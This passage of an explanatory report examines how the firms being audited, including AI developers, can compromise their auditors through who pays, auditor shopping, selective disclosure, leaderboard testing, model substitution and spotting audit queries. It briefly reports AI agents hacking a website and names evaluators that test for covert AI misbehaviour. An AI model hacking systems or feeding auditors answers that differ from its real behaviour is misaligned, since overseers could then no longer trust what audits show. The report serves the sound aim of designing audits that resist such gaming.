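The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might have learned to bribe the colleges if it had continued. It also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. About 30% of the factories in each group filed no report in the first year, and the researchers suspect that those under the ordinary rules included some of the dirtiest.

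### Credit ratings, exhaust tests and factory inspections

Studies of other markets help to separate the effects of payment from those of choice, although none of them assigned auditors at random.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974, so for about four years issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other to rate the same bonds. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's during those years, and that its ratings rose to match once it charged issuers too. It raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. This pattern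 is hard to explain by a change of method unrelated to who paid, although a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate.

More recent evidence from credit rating agencies supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study of a single agency by Griffin and Tang. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

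Drivers in the state of New York can choose which private garage tests their car's exhaust, but the state restricts what garages may charge, so garages cannot easily compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Restricting fees therefore doesn't stop customers from shopping for a lenient garage. It may even encourage them to, because leniency becomes one of the few ways garages can compete.

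Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory may pay. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't, but the finding is still useful because few markets have both arrangements side by side. Auditors also reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. Familiarity may have made them more lenient, or the factory may have fixed the problems found on the last visit, and a brand reading the report would struggle to tell which.

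### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor depends on its reputation. If the public discovers that its reports are false, those reports become worthless to all its clients, so the auditor should not risk its whole business to please one client.

Whether reputation keeps an auditor honest depends on how many clients it has and how likely it is to be caught lying. Suppose an auditor has 20 equally valuable clients and will lose one of them by reporting honestly. If it lies and is exposed, it loses all 20, so lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. If the auditor has just two clients, honesty costs it half its income, and lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Reputation is therefore more likely to keep a large accounting firm with hundreds of clients honest than a small specialist whose field has only a handful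 of potential clients.

Even a large firm can value one client too highly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company whose accounts it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud there. Enron's collapse in 2001 also destroyed Arthur Andersen. The risk of ruining its reputation, and with it the business, had not deterred the firm. People inside an auditing firm may also gain from keeping a client happy long before the firm suffers for it.

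A reputation for accuracy also has to be worth something to the client. Firms with safe products may pay extra for an auditor whose passes people believe, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in Gujarat that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. But the regulator there treated all reports as unreliable, so most factories had little to gain from a credible one. The researchers suggest that concentrated markets should give auditors stronger reasons to protect their reputations, because a few large audit firms have more to lose. But they add, citing recent American experience, that even very concentrated markets need outside supervision. Reputation works best where somebody regularly compares auditors' reports with the truth, as backchecks do.

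### Who pays the evaluators of AI?

By late 2026, a small group of evaluators had become important to AI companies' claims about safety. No law required the companies to hire them or governed the terms. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the evaluators as mostly nonprofits. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US president had all endorsed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, yet the article reported that nobody had settled how to fund them.

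METR, a nonprofit that assesses what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, tries hard not to depend on those developers for money. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does not charge for its risk assessments, and it took no payment when it sent people into OpenAI to investigate how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

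An auditor that refuses fees can still have other ties to the firms it audits. METR's founder, Barnes, says that developers give METR free use of their systems, which would otherwise be expensive, and that several do so for general research as well as for particular evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported METR's disclosure that this free use and its work with unreleased systems give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. Although a developer has no fee to cut, it can decline to invite METR back. METR can escape that pressure only when it doesn't need an invitation, as in its 2025 evaluations of systems from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR's *How we recommend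 assessing risks of loss of control* lists as having no company involvement.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still depend on donors who gain when developers prosper. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online article about the finances of AI safety groups, points out that a few charitable funders support many of the same organisations. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR has since broadened its support, and its current backers include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who helps finance that fund, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. A donor with a stake in a developer has less control over an evaluator than a paying client does, and there is no sign that Tallinn has used his position to influence METR's findings.

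The position of most other evaluators is less clear. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, is a nonprofit, but nonprofits can charge clients. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, started in 2023 with charitable money and now also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its assessment of OpenAI follows several joint research projects with the company. Those projects gave Apollo Research useful knowledge of OpenAI's systems, but they also created the kind of long relationship that was associated with fewer reported violations in supplier factories.

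OpenAI has paid some of its outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs among those who had tested one of its systems. It said that it had sometimes paid private consultants, but never made payment conditional on what they found. This removes the most direct form of pressure but still leaves room for auditor shopping, because a tester who expects to be considered for the next contract has a reason to please the company. New York's garages compete on leniency even though they charge a similar fee whether a car passes or fails.

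An auditor may have commercial ties to the audited firm that are worth much more than the audit fee. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. NPR noted that Accenture also has a partnership to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Arthur Andersen had the same problem at Enron, where it risked losing lucrative consulting work as well as the audit. In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI systems, as one of its four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz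 thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can be valuable for safety, but a regulator should not give it the weight of an independent audit.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Companies have legitimate reasons to vet people who will see trade secrets, and a veto limited to security risks would not necessarily favour lenient assessors. But a general veto lets a company pick lenient individual auditors even after it has chosen a strict organisation.

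### Taking the choice and the money away from the developer

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Contributions would grow with the industry, and no assessor would depend on a single developer's fee.

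The plan relies on companies choosing to join and keep paying. If contributions are voluntary, a fund may lose members when its assessors embarrass them, and the assessors will know this. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat. The plan also has the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, start the fund, so the industry could influence who runs it and which assessors qualify. The plan does include a protected channel for assessors to report interference, as well as sanctions for companies that retaliate. But it has nothing like Gujarat's backchecks to show whether the chosen assessors are accurate, and nobody knows how much of the improvement in Gujarat would have survived without those checks.

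A regulator or another outside body could also assign the evaluators. Politicians have been reluctant to do this in other markets. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead. For AI, the immediate obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. NPR's sources estimate that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, and many are specialists, so a random draw might send a biology group to examine cybersecurity. An assigning body would have to draw from a short list for each subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client. This would suit AI companies, but it would also give personal ties more time to develop.

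Assignment also requires access, and a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse access unless a law prevents it. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest systems should give outside evaluators free access for testing. Evaluators with a right to free access have less reason to feel that they owe the developer a favour, but the benefit is limited while developers can still choose which evaluators receive it.

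Rotation and cooling-off periods deal with personal relationships between auditors and the firms they audit. Rotation forces a firm to change its auditor after a set time, and Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for AI. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row with the same firm, and 29% of readings were still false. An auditor that must leave one client needs another, and a reputation for leniency helps it find one. Rotation may still reduce the effect of familiarity, but it is a poor substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the audited firm.

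A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and the firm it audits. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if one of its auditors leaves to become that company's chief executive or finance chief. AI evaluators have no comparable general rule, although staff often move between evaluators and developers, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may still own shares in the company they assess. A long waiting period would exclude many qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety assessment for nuclear power and AI, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator could bar people who own shares in a company or recently worked there from assessing it, while letting them assess others, but this would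 not address the conflict of interest for staff who hope to work there later.

Governments could pay auditors themselves, but the terms of payment affect whether auditors have a reason to be careful. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones. AI companies can, and some of them behave safely only if their auditor is careful. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, an auditor whose care leads companies to behave safely earns nothing. The paper instead proposes paying every auditor unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

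In a simplified version, suppose careful auditing costs €1 million more per client than careless auditing, and the government offers the auditor €5 million. A careful auditor keeps €4 million after the extra cost. A careless auditor's client behaves unsafely, and the auditor loses the whole payment if the government finds out. Careful auditing is therefore more profitable if the government discovers more than 20% of these failures. If the government offers only €2 million, it has to discover more than 50%.

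Gujarat's accuracy pay similarly rewarded auditors for being right rather than for finding violations. The colleges could return to a factory a few days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. For AI, a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests and expose invented or careless results, but if neither has a test for a particular danger, both will miss it and their reports will agree. The government would then learn of the failure only when the danger appeared in use, and would keep paying the careless auditor in full until then.

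## What can be learned when the audited firm chooses which results are seen?

A firm that chooses which audit results to pass on can mislead a decision maker by withholding the bad ones, even if every result it shares is accurate. This practice is called selective disclosure.

### How true results mislead

In the example of the 1,000 systems, an honest audit passes 20% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. Suppose that every firm now commissions three honest audits of its system and shows the decision maker a single pass if it gets one. If the audits' errors are independent, an unsafe system has a 49% chance of passing at least once, and a safe one almost always does. The risk after a pass rises from 2.4% to 5.1%, just over the decision maker's limit. With ten audits per system, it rises to 9.0%. A decision maker who saw one pass and two failures for the same system would put the risk at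 61%. (In practice, auditors often share blind spots, so repeated attempts help an unsafe system less than this.)

Reporting only the best score also inflates results, as it did for the simulated firm that reported the highest of its five estimates. If a firm tests ten equally good versions of a product and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, where a standard error is the typical error in a score. The excess rises to about 2.0 standard errors with 27 versions and 2.5 with 100. On a test with a standard error of two points, ten versions that all deserve a 70 will produce a best score of about 73. Readers who see only the 73 have no reason to subtract the extra three points, because they don't know that the firm tested ten versions.

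Firms also have a good reason to test many versions, because it helps them find the best one. Suppose the versions' true quality varies as much as the measurement error does. The top scorer among ten will then score about 2.2 standard errors above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, so the firm has found a better product but still overstates how good it is.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

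Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores and a public ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions there under anonymous labels and needed to have a public score only for the version they released. In early 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

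The researchers could not see how those versions had scored, so they ran a small experiment. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from that error. The margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score a little over 20 points too high on average.

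LMArena estimates that private testing raises the best score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that showed a 100-point gain, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair, and the paper also describes the simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

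LMArena's best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. These fresh votes played no part in selecting the model, so they are free of the selection bias. If a score combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 fresh ones, about half of the inflation remains, and after 27,000 fresh votes about a tenth does. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) issued in September, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived. The organisation is now called Arena, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps that rule but still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. A later policy from Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. Without that requirement, a good score could belong to a model that no customer can use.

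Fresh votes correct the winner's score but leave the other scores hidden. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored these hidden scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a developer is doing. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. The fresh votes are probably enough for someone choosing between released chatbots, but a safety regulator has more use for the discarded results. If 26 versions of a system failed a safety test and the 27th passed, the regulator should suspect that the pass was luck, or that the developer does not understand what makes its system safe.

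### Why silence should be bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that withholding results should fail even without a rule against it: Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose firms' audit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each firm can publish or withhold its score but cannot alter it. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no firm published, buyers would expect 50 from each, so every firm above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then realise that the silent firms average only 25, and firms between 25 and 50 would publish as well. The average of the remaining silent firms would fall to 12.5, and the process would repeat until only the worst firm had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it can happen without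 a disclosure law if buyers assume the worst about firms that stay silent.

Unravelling stops early if buyers don't know which firms have a score. Suppose that half the firms, no better or worse than the rest, have never had an audit. A silent firm may then have nothing to publish, so buyers can't assume it is one of the worst. Buyers end up valuing silent firms at 41, and every firm with a score below 41 hides it. About 29% of the silent firms are concealing a low score, but buyers can't tell which. Even if 90% of firms have a score, those with scores below 24 can still hide them.

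The cost of publishing has a similar effect. If publishing costs a firm as much as ten points of score would earn it, firms scoring below 20 stay silent. A firm with 20 points would be left with the value of only 10 after paying, and buyers expect a silent firm to have 10. Publishing can also cost more when the results are bad, for instance if an injured customer could use them in court.

Readers may also not suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result. If half of them assume that such a firm is average, and a firm's income depends on the average opinion of all readers, firms scoring below 33 do better by staying silent.

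Being suspicious when a firm publishes nothing also does little to help readers when a firm tests ten versions and publishes only the best result. Readers see a published result, and unless they know about the other nine tests, they can't tell that any results are missing.

### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 created the conditions under which unravelling fails. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum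 ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders therefore cannot count the employers that break the law, a situation the study calls null compliance.

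Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. One employer published ratios below 0.8 and later removed the report, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

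Employers have a financial reason to withhold audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low ratio posted on the employer's website would help the person suing. That risk has probably grown. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the state changed its law in December 2025 to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if they are unintended.

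A larger collection shows that employers do not hide every unfavourable number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for reports and by November 2024 had found 44, containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with automated features. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Each audit contains many ratios, so most individual ratios could still look good.

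The published audits also left room for choices that readers could not check. In 83% of them, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants. If all those applicants had belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues regard that as an unlikely extreme. Some auditors tested tools on invented applicants, in some cases with randomly generated scores. Some employers erased the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address.

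The New York State Comptroller published the latest official review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises its findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

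The department accepted most of the recommendations and has since become more forceful in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a growing budget and a research division of 36 people to help build cases. Reading published audits more carefully would catch errors like those the Comptroller found, but it would not catch employers that publish nothing. The department has promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which could help by showing who is using a tool that needs an audit.

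### Picking one model from many

A developer can also hide the search that produced its model, in which case there may never be an unfavourable audit report. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer could choose among such models to get the answer it wanted.

The researchers used four public datasets to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower would repay a loan or a defendant would be rearrested. For each dataset, they chose the model that an impartial analyst would have picked. They then trained between 2,400 and 2,800 models by varying ordinary choices, such as the type of model and the treatment of missing values, and kept those whose error was no more than 1% worse than that of the impartial analyst's model. At least one of the models they kept reversed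 the impartial analyst's model's decision for 38% of defendants, 13% of applicants for home-equity loans, 5% of people in a dataset about income, and 49% in a German credit dataset, which had only 200 people in the test group. When the models also had to pass four further checks, including one for bias, the shares fell to 23%, 9%, 3% and 35%, respectively.

Chou and colleagues call this soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, the developer trains a model normally and then edits the numbers inside it. If the model has enough of these numbers, the developer can make the edits cancel out for everyone except one person. In the experiments, hard manipulation could reverse the decision for any one individual, with a single exception, in the groups used to check accuracy, while keeping the model's error within the same 1% limit.

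Soft manipulation can also shift the kind of overall figure that audits report. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The impartial analyst's model gave an estimate of 32%. Almost equally accurate models gave estimates from −11% to 48%, and models that passed the further checks gave 1% to 32%.

Whether an auditor can detect either kind of manipulation depends on what the developer has to disclose. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

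| What the auditor receives | Edited model (hard manipulation) | Hand-picked model (soft manipulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Black-box access | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Detected | Missed |
| A search plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor who has the data and code can retrain the model. If the developer edited the original after training, the retrained model will not match it. But if the developer trained thousands of models and picked one, the retrained model will match, and the code for that model will not show that the developer tried and dropped the others.

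Pre-registration closes this gap. Before starting, the developer files a plan stating which models it will try and how it will choose between them. The auditor can then use the data and code to check that the plan leads to the disclosed model. The plan is of little use without the data and code, because the auditor cannot tell whether the developer followed it.

This analysis assumes that developers will describe a search vaguely but will not lie outright, which could bring severe penalties. Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in ten areas that include hiring, insurance and forensic DNA analysis. All ten areas require some documentation, and in most of them a regulator or court can ask for code or data, but none requires pre-registration.

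The experiments used small prediction models that are cheap to train. Nobody could train 2,000 versions of a leading AI system from scratch, but a developer can vary the last stages of training for much less, as Meta's 27 versions suggest, and can change a finished system's settings and instructions almost for free.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have registered their tests in advance for much longer than AI developers have. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of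 the earlier ones, had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and this public register required researchers to declare their main outcome.

Researchers who have not declared a main outcome can measure many things and emphasise whichever turns out best. At the usual threshold for significance, a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, but a 22% chance on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented those measures as the main result, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. Researchers rarely leave trials this large unpublished, so unpublished trials are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the earlier and later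 results.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown that registration caused the fall. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so any other change around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, which rules out the explanation that later trials tested treatments against stronger competitors.

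The paper's list of trials raises two further doubts. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials began before the register opened in 2000, so they must have registered after they had started. They may still have declared their outcomes before anyone knew the results, but registration cannot have influenced their design. Also, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, compared with only about four of the later ones. This cannot fully explain the drop in trials showing a benefit, though, because the share also fell among trials whose main outcome was deaths, heart attacks or similar events, from about seven in 14 to one in 21.

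The 12 trials with a benefit on another measure are the strongest evidence in the paper, because they show how often researchers could have selected a favorable result to report under the old rules. How often they did so before 2000 remains unknown.

### What registration can repair

With a complete register, readers know how many tests were run, so they can correct a best score for the number of attempts and treat a missing result as a bad one. This restores the conditions for unravelling. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every bias audit to a public repository and keep old reports available. This would stop employers from quietly replacing a report, but the repository would still omit employers that never submitted one. For a missing report to be informative, the city would also need to know which employers use the tools. It could require every large employer to declare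 whether it uses them, so that an employer with something to hide would have to lie to a regulator rather than stay silent.

Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. Medical researchers cannot know how a trial will turn out before treating any patients, so a plan filed at the start is a real commitment. An AI developer can run a known test in private as often as it likes and then register a version it already knows will pass. Registration therefore needs to be combined with evidence that the developer could not have seen when it chose which version to register. Arena's fresh votes are one example, and an outside assessor could also write new questions after the developer has committed to a version.

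A duty to report every result can also discourage testing. *Null Compliance* describes the risk of deliberate ignorance, in which a firm avoids finding out something that could be used against it. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to test. Firms would object less to reporting if they could give all their results to a regulator in confidence, which would spare them some of the legal and security risks of publication, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the results. The regulator would also need to receive them directly from the assessor, since a firm with the right to edit or approve a report can choose which findings it includes.

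Chou and colleagues consider pre-registering a plan cheap and simple for a one-off analysis, such as expert evidence in a court case, but doubt that it suits a system whose developer keeps revising both the model and its goals. They recommend that developers of such systems keep a dated copy of every version, so that anyone who disputes a decision can have it checked against the model that made it.

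Complete reporting also does not ensure that the results are true. Auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to the regulator, but many of the readings in them were false.

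## Can the audit procedure itself be made hard to game?

Even a complete and truthful report describes only the model that the auditor examined. A firm can show the auditor a compliant model and then deploy another that agrees with it only on the inspected cases. Most research on this practice, called model substitution, concerns bias audits of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision. A gap of zero counts as fair.

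### Swapping the model after the audit

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants and shows the auditor a model that approves 50 of each. The auditor checks 50 men and 50 women and finds 25 approvals in each group. The lender then deploys a model that keeps those 100 answers but approves all the unchecked men and none of the unchecked women. This model approves 75 men and 25 women, a gap of 50 percentage points, but an auditor who rechecks the same 100 people will still find 25 approvals in each group.

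*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines an audit that rules this out. An audit is manipulation-proof to within a margin *ε* if every model the firm could deploy without contradicting its recorded answers has a gap within *ε* of the auditor's estimate. The lender's auditor estimated the original gap exactly, but the audit fails this test for any margin below 50 points.

How hard an audit is to game depends largely on which models the firm could deploy. If the auditor knows that the lender adds up a few weighted figures, such as income and debt, and approves everyone above a cut-off, the auditor can test some well-chosen applicants near the cut-off and infer roughly how the lender will treat everyone else. The auditor can't do this with a flexible model, because it can memorise the answers for one set of applicants and treat all others in any way. *Under manipulations, are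 some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no method of choosing cases gives a better guarantee than picking them at random.

### How much room a finite audit leaves

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a firm can always widen the gap after an audit. Their auditor inspects at most *B* cases from a fixed dataset, and the firm may then deploy any model that gives the same answers on those cases. Let *N* be the number of answers that the firm could change to widen the gap, which are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other. Let *s*<sub>max</sub> be the size of the larger group. Whichever cases the auditor picks, the firm can widen the gap by at least

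(*N* − *B*)/*s*<sub>max</sub>,

or by zero if *B* is larger than *N*. Each inspected case protects at most one of the *N* answers, and the firm can change all the rest.

Suppose a certified model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The firm could widen the gap by approving the 400 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so *N* is 900. With an audit of 100 cases, the firm could still widen the gap by 80 percentage points. Only an audit of 900 cases reduces that to zero.

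The auditor in this calculation can spend every inspection on the answers that the firm most wants to change. Such a sample would give a misleading picture of the certified model, so Verma and colleagues also studied auditors whose sample must reproduce the model's true gap to within a tolerance *α*. If the auditor takes equal numbers from both groups and the groups are the same size, *s*, the guaranteed room becomes

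(*N* − ½*B*(1 + *t*))/*s*,

where *t* is the certified model's gap plus *α*. The table applies both formulas to the example.

| Cases inspected | No tolerance rule | Tolerance of 30 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 points | 83 points | 84 points |
| 500 | 40 points | 55 points | 61 points |
| 900 | 0 points | 27 points | 38 points |

In a representative sample, many inspections go to answers that the firm did not want to change. A looser tolerance lets the auditor concentrate on the answers the firm did want to change, but the certificate then describes the model less accurately.

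The formulas understate the firm's room to game the audit because they assume the auditor already knows how the model answers every case when choosing which to inspect. They also count only changes that widen the gap in its original direction, although a firm might gain from reversing it. But they overstate the firm's room by assuming it can deploy any model at all. Verma and colleagues ran the audit on public data about students, borrowers and defendants, using logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) and, for the students, also a small neural network. The simulated firms had less room than the formulas gave. With logistic regression on the defendants' data, little room remained once the auditor had inspected about 50 cases.

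Substitution also depends on the auditor never asking about anyone new. If the auditor can return after deployment with new cases and get the same answers customers get, they would have a good chance of noticing a 50-point gap.

### What the auditor should keep secret

A firm can also give false answers during the audit if it can tell the auditor's questions from its customers'. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a case reported by Reuters in 2025. Japanese regulators were investigating scam advertisements by searching Meta's public advertisement library for keywords and celebrities' names. Meta tracked the terms they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made the library look cleaner, and Meta avoided the expense of vetting advertisements systematically.

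An auditor who cannot see what customers receive needs some other idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call this the auditor's prior and define it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. They prove that a prior known to the firm offers no protection, because the firm can choose answers that are both fair and plausible. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have condemned the firm without an audit.

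They therefore propose a private prior, made from cases for which the auditor has collected the correct answers. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 such cases and will suspect a firm that gets more than 150 wrong. The firm's model gets 120 wrong before any tampering, and the firm must change 60 answers to look fair. If it picks them blindly, about 53 of the changes will spoil a correct answer and seven will repair a wrong one, which raises the total to 166 errors, enough to make the auditor suspicious. If it knows the correct answers, it can repair 30 errors and spoil 30 correct answers, and the total stays at 120. A clever firm without that knowledge would change borderline cases, where its own answers are least reliable, and would do somewhat better than if it picked blindly.

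This method fails when the correct answers show no gap between the groups. A firm that fakes fairness then moves its answers closer to the correct ones, which makes them look more plausible.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits on census data and photographs of celebrities, and found that firms could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, usually all of the model's unfairness. When they raised the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness a firm could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so the auditor could treat even a few errors as suspicious. On harder tasks, models that haven't been manipulated also make many mistakes, so a dishonest firm can hide its changes among them.

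### Hiding the questions among many others

Godinot and colleagues designed what they call an oblivious audit, in which the firm answers many questions without learning which of them count. It works as follows:

1. The firm and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
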